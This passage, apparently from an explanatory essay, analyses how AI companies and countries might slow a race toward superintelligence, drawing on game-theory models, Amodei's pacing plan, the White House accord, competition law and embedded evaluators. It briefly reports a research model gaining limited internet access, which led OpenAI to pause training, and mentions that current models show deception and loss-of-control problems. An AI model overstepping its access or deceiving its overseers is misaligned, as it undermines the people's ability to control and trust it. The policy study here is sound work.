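Here, s is the chance that a racing country's system is safe (0.85), and P is the country's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. B measures how much racing improves its odds of winning, and equals 1.5 in the main example.

Suppose the countries are level, so that P is 0.5, and the loser gets nothing (W = 1). Racing against a country that has paused then raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. The table shows what each combination is worth to one country:

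| Cost of a disaster (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause |

If a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, both countries race, even though both would be better off pausing. If it is five times as bad, they are in a trust dilemma, and a country should pause if it sees at least a one-in-five chance that its rival will too. If it is ten times as bad, a country should pause whatever its rival does. These thresholds are lower when the gap between winning and coming second is smaller. If second place is worth 30% as much as winning, the trust dilemma begins when a disaster is 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, and pausing is best whatever the rival does once it is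 5.9 times as bad.

A long lead has mixed effects in this model. If C is 3 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, the leader will pause even if its rival races. This fits the argument that a lead allows more care. However, the trailing country now gains by racing, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall chance of disaster is then about 6%, lower than the 15% when both race. But two evenly matched countries that trusted each other could avoid the risk entirely by both pausing.

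The model depends heavily on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The same figure determines how much speed a country gains by racing, so their formulas can't describe a leader who thinks racing is both fast and safe. If the speed advantage stays the same but a leader believes the chance of disaster is 1%, a mutual pause is stable only if a disaster is at least 38 times as bad as winning is good.

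Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Most of the government action they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Some of the paper's authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligence.

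### The facts that would settle it

Whether the United States should build superintelligence depends most on the chance of losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which that chance is 10%. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. On these numbers it should go ahead, but it should hold back if the chance of losing control were 30%, or if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%.

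Nobody can measure the chance of losing control, and experts disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The two presidents seem to see the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi's remark does not show that China would give up an advantage to reduce the risk.

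Even if the danger is large, a lead could be useful if the United States used it to work on safety. History gives little reason to expect this. The Manhattan Project did not slow down after Germany's defeat, and the United States kept building missiles after it learned it was ahead. Both were military programmes, so they are imperfect guides to what companies would do. The chip rule may soon provide better evidence. If the American lead grows in 2027 and the government then requires longer safety tests, Anthropic's argument will look much stronger. If companies instead release models as fast as before, the rule will have made the United States more powerful without making AI development safer.

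## Can rivals slow down together?

A developer with a long lead can slow down and still finish first, but AI companies rarely have a long lead. If rivals slowed down together, none of them would lose its place. In September 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg, of MIT, and Andrew Koh, of Columbia University, worked out the conditions under which companies that care only about profit would do this without a law forcing them to.

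### When slowing down pays

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is below full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

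Progress raises a company's own profit at rate a and lowers its rival's at rate b, with a larger than b. If both companies race, their profits grow by a − b a year until disaster strikes. If both pace themselves, staying level with safety knowledge, their profits grow by only g(a − b) a year, but there is no danger. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the companies discount future profits at a rate r. For each dollar of current annual profit, a company is then worth

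1 / (r − (a − b) + λ) if both race, and

1 / (r − g(a − b)) if both pace.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down. If g is 0.5 and a − b is 0.2 a year, the hazard must be at least 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster in the first year. When safety knowledge advances faster, the companies give up less, so raising g to 0.8 lowers the threshold to 0.04 a year.

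Even above this threshold, both companies may keep racing. A leader that slows to speed g while its rival continues at full speed gives up (1 − g)a of growth a year, because the rival's progress hurts the leader's profits whether or not it slows. The leader is also safe only until the rival overtakes it. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a, which is 0.15 a year if a is 0.3 and b is 0.1.

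| Hazard per year (g = 0.5, a = 0.3, b = 0.1) | What two self-interested companies can keep doing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

In the middle range, each company would earn more if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead earns 1.5% less if it slows down until its rival catches up than if it races from the start. The middle range widens as b grows, so companies that take a lot of business from each other are more likely to get stuck in a race that neither wants.

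Pacing often has to start with the leader holding back until the other company catches up. Both then advance as safety knowledge improves. The leader will do this only if capability is not too far ahead of safety. Otherwise, waiting takes so long and remains so dangerous that the leader prefers to carry on. An understanding becomes harder to reach the longer companies put it off.

Estimates of the actual hazard vary too widely to show which row of the table describes AI. The AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months implies an average hazard of 0.92 a year, far above both thresholds. A 5% to 10% chance spread over ten years implies only 0.005 to 0.01 a year, which is far below them. The thresholds also rise when profits grow quickly. If racing doubled both companies' profits every year, pacing would be worthwhile only at a hazard of about 0.35 or more.

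Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies know where the danger starts, though no AI company does, and that safety knowledge advances at the same rate however much the companies spend on it. The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a disaster costs a company only its own profits. Executives who also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower hazard.

### Secret progress

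AI companies use new models privately before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A company that breaks an understanding to slow down can then race in secret, build a lead and keep it even after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

At the table's discount rate of 0.25 a year and hazard of 0.105, pacing holds only if companies can hide their progress for no more than about eight months. At a hazard of 0.12, it holds if they can hide it for up to about three years. Openness makes no difference when the hazard is below 0.10, where pacing never lasts, or above 0.15, where pacing can last however long companies can hide their progress.

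Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside them. Such evaluators would catch cheats, and in the middle range they could also make possible an understanding between rivals that would otherwise collapse.

### From a petition to a delay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing these tools before the government got involved. A later version of *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,386 signatures, includes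 a warning from Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, that the plan works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in the following months. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI didn't wait for its rivals to pause in either case. Both pauses were short and dealt with problems in its own laboratory, so they provide little evidence about whether it would slow down to give the whole industry more time.

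Between the two pauses, on September 12, Amodei proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei does not want to halt training, and he expects progress to keep feeling fast. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models show many of these problems, so slowing down would give researchers time to study them.

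Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that by that evening Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had come out against slowing down two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the proposal. Agreeing in public required little of the companies. Martin describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

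The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, provides little of that assurance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The accord sets out four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
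2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord includes no penalties or new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company may go, and Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race.

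Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

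*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to projects such as alignment. In a Chinese report of December 1, the technology site InfoQ adds that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of others and now reviews the safety of any important new training method before using it. Anthropic had also restricted its staff's use of one new model during further testing.

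Under its other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety research during that time. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

OpenAI published its answer, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for what Altman called "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. They think even a perfectly aligned system could become too advanced for people to control in practice. According to InfoQ, they propose an industry-wide limit that would rise as safety methods improved, and they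 would require every developer to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each new threshold of capability.

These limits would require companies to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using pretraining loss, which leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company could stay within such a limit and still make its models much more capable.

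### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's latest essay a step in the right direction but says it does not go far enough. Anthropic's training delay applies only to its next model, so it probably slows the industry as a whole by less than six weeks.

The waiting period could matter more because it applies to each new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The industry-wide effect would presumably be even smaller if rivals did not adopt the same wait.

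Amodei has argued that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay keeps growing in proportion to the wait for each new model, gaining even one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months per model. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, because he doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, so the waits would add up to 84 days.

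Amodei doesn't claim that 14 days is enough, but the wait prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. It also gives other companies a simple rule to copy, and lengthening an existing waiting period would be much easier than inventing one during an emergency.

### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products looks a lot like a cartel. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court held that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI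 companies that agreed to slow down because racing makes them careless would be making a similar argument.

Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by GovAI, names competition law as a main obstacle. It suggests that developers pause when tests find dangerous abilities, and describes four ways to arrange this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves when to pause, have a single auditor test all their models and then pause if any model fails, or be required by law to run the tests and pause. A direct agreement between developers carries the most legal risk, and a law carries the least because companies that obey it aren't making a deal with each other.

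The government could also approve an agreement to slow down. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials would have to find that a slowdown served national defence, which would be awkward for an administration that considers speed essential to national defence.

Companies may not need an agreement to slow down together. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company goes slowly as long as it sees the other doing the same, and races permanently once the other speeds up. American courts generally don't punish companies just for matching each other's behaviour. Anthropic's waiting period fits this approach because Anthropic adopted it alone and rivals can copy it without signing anything. But slowing down this way depends even more than a formal agreement would on each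 company being able to see what the others are doing.

### Checking what companies do

Amodei proposes to address that problem with embedded evaluators, who would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei now wants the law to require them at every frontier company.

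During the waiting period, rivals could check computer records to see whether anyone had used a new model in its first 14 days. Deciding what people had used it for would be harder. Removing bad examples from training data, for instance, can make the next model both safer and more capable, so a company could honestly call the same project safety research or capability research.

Dave Karpf, who has studied the essays of technology executives for years, thinks the comparison with banks fails. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that the government requires bank supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of that, he expects they would soon apply for jobs at the company they were checking. If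 Anthropic's backers paid them well, they would depend on those backers. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic supports part of this criticism, because the company cut so much of the evidence before publication. But METR could still publish its finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed. That finding matters more than the details for an understanding between rivals, because a competitor needs to know whether Anthropic is speeding up but not how.

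A law could fix much of what Karpf objects to. It could bar companies from denying evaluators access and require the whole industry to fund their pay. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already pays its examiners from compulsory fees on national banks. Matching the salaries of frontier AI companies would be expensive, but a few dozen evaluators would cost very little compared with a training run.

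### Companies that stay out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how capable the leading system is, no matter who built it. Even if two companies paused completely, a third that joined the race would soon make the hazard as high as before. The companies most willing to slow down would lose their position without making anyone safer.

Amodei therefore wants legislation built on five principles. InfoQ describes what each would involve:

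- **Risk assessment:** a company assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or puts one to use internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or an approved outsider tests models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government can stop a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company has to admit them.
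- **A speed limit:** new frontier models cannot help improve their successors for 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing:** a company cannot go on training or using a model that has passed a capability threshold unless its safety meets the matching standard.

Only the last two directly limit speed. The pacing rule could have the larger effect because it has no fixed end date. If safety research stalled, development would stall too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. How well the rule worked would depend on who set the standards and whether a regulator would really stop a company worth over a trillion dollars.

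The US government has shown that it can intervene quickly. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. But new legislation needs Congress, and Trump has resisted new safety rules. States could act sooner, but a federal law might pre-empt them, meaning it would bar them from making their own rules on the same subject. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, says a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes.

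### China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The four-month delay from a 60-day waiting period is shorter than that, but the extra year or two he hopes for would use up the whole lead. His plan therefore needs either a longer lead or some cooperation from China.

Mowshowitz supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and the equipment for making them, and welcomes the new US-China hotline for AI incidents. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

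Lifland and the AI Futures Project want the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, they would have the United States resume, go as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

Much of this disagreement comes from different views of how hard alignment is. If one more year of work would make AI reasonably safe, the United States might gain that year from its lead and tighter export controls. If the work takes many years, no likely lead is long enough and an agreement with China becomes essential. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States would lose part of its lead attempting an agreement if China refused. It would lose less if the November chip rule slowed Chinese developers during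 the pause.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries. If so, secrecy is a bigger obstacle between them than between companies. Evaluators from METR can work at Anthropic's offices, but neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the kind of access an employee has to its best laboratories. The two countries would need to check something easier to observe from outside, such as how many chips large data centres contain and how much power those centres use.

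### Does slowing down protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the companies asking for a slower race are the ones that would gain from it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of his September plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time and was not worried enough to delay its share sale. A slower race might also help OpenAI, because its revenue is flat and its computing bills are huge. Some online commenters quoted by InfoQ accuse it of asking for a freeze before its money runs out.

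Sacks has made the most specific accusation. According to InfoQ, he says that a model bill Anthropic has circulated in Congress covers any AI model trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Today's frontier models take about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many, and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. The bill would also count all the training a model has ever had, so a start-up that made small changes to a large open-weight model might need audits and embedded evaluators. These are a fixed cost that Anthropic can easily afford and the start-up can't. Amodei says he supports rules that fall only or mainly on frontier companies.

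Sacks's objection to how the bill counts training is good but easy to address. The EU's guidelines, for example, treat a company that modifies a model as responsible for it only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Choosing the right threshold is harder. If training methods keep becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year, the rate Bengio and colleagues gave in 2024, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about five years. A high threshold spares small companies now but would miss equally dangerous models later, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering it or test what models can do.

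Fudenberg and Koh's condition helps distinguish a safety measure from a cartel. They assume that a company's own progress helps its profits (a) more than its rival's progress hurts them (b). Such companies lose money by slowing down together unless the danger is real. If b were larger than a, the threshold (1 − g)(a − b) would be negative, and both companies would profit from a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. That could happen in a market with few new customers, where each company grows mainly by taking the other's customers. It doesn't describe 2026 well, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in eight months. If growth stalled across the industry, a proposal to slow down would deserve more suspicion.

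Anthropic has also made sacrifices recently by delaying its own model, moving engineers away from building the next one and adopting a waiting period that doesn't bind its rivals. Investors didn't seem to mind, as its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh. They may have decided that the delay was too short to matter, or that rules modeled on Anthropic's approach would benefit the company.

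Some critics worry less about profits than about who gets to use the best models. If developers hold back their strongest systems, governments and the companies' own staff may use them while the public is left with weaker ones. Anthropic's waiting period avoids part of this problem because it restricts the company's research rather than its customers. But Anthropic has also decided to hold back some new models until its filters against misuse improve, which does limit public access. Embedded evaluators would at least let the public learn how far ahead the private systems were.
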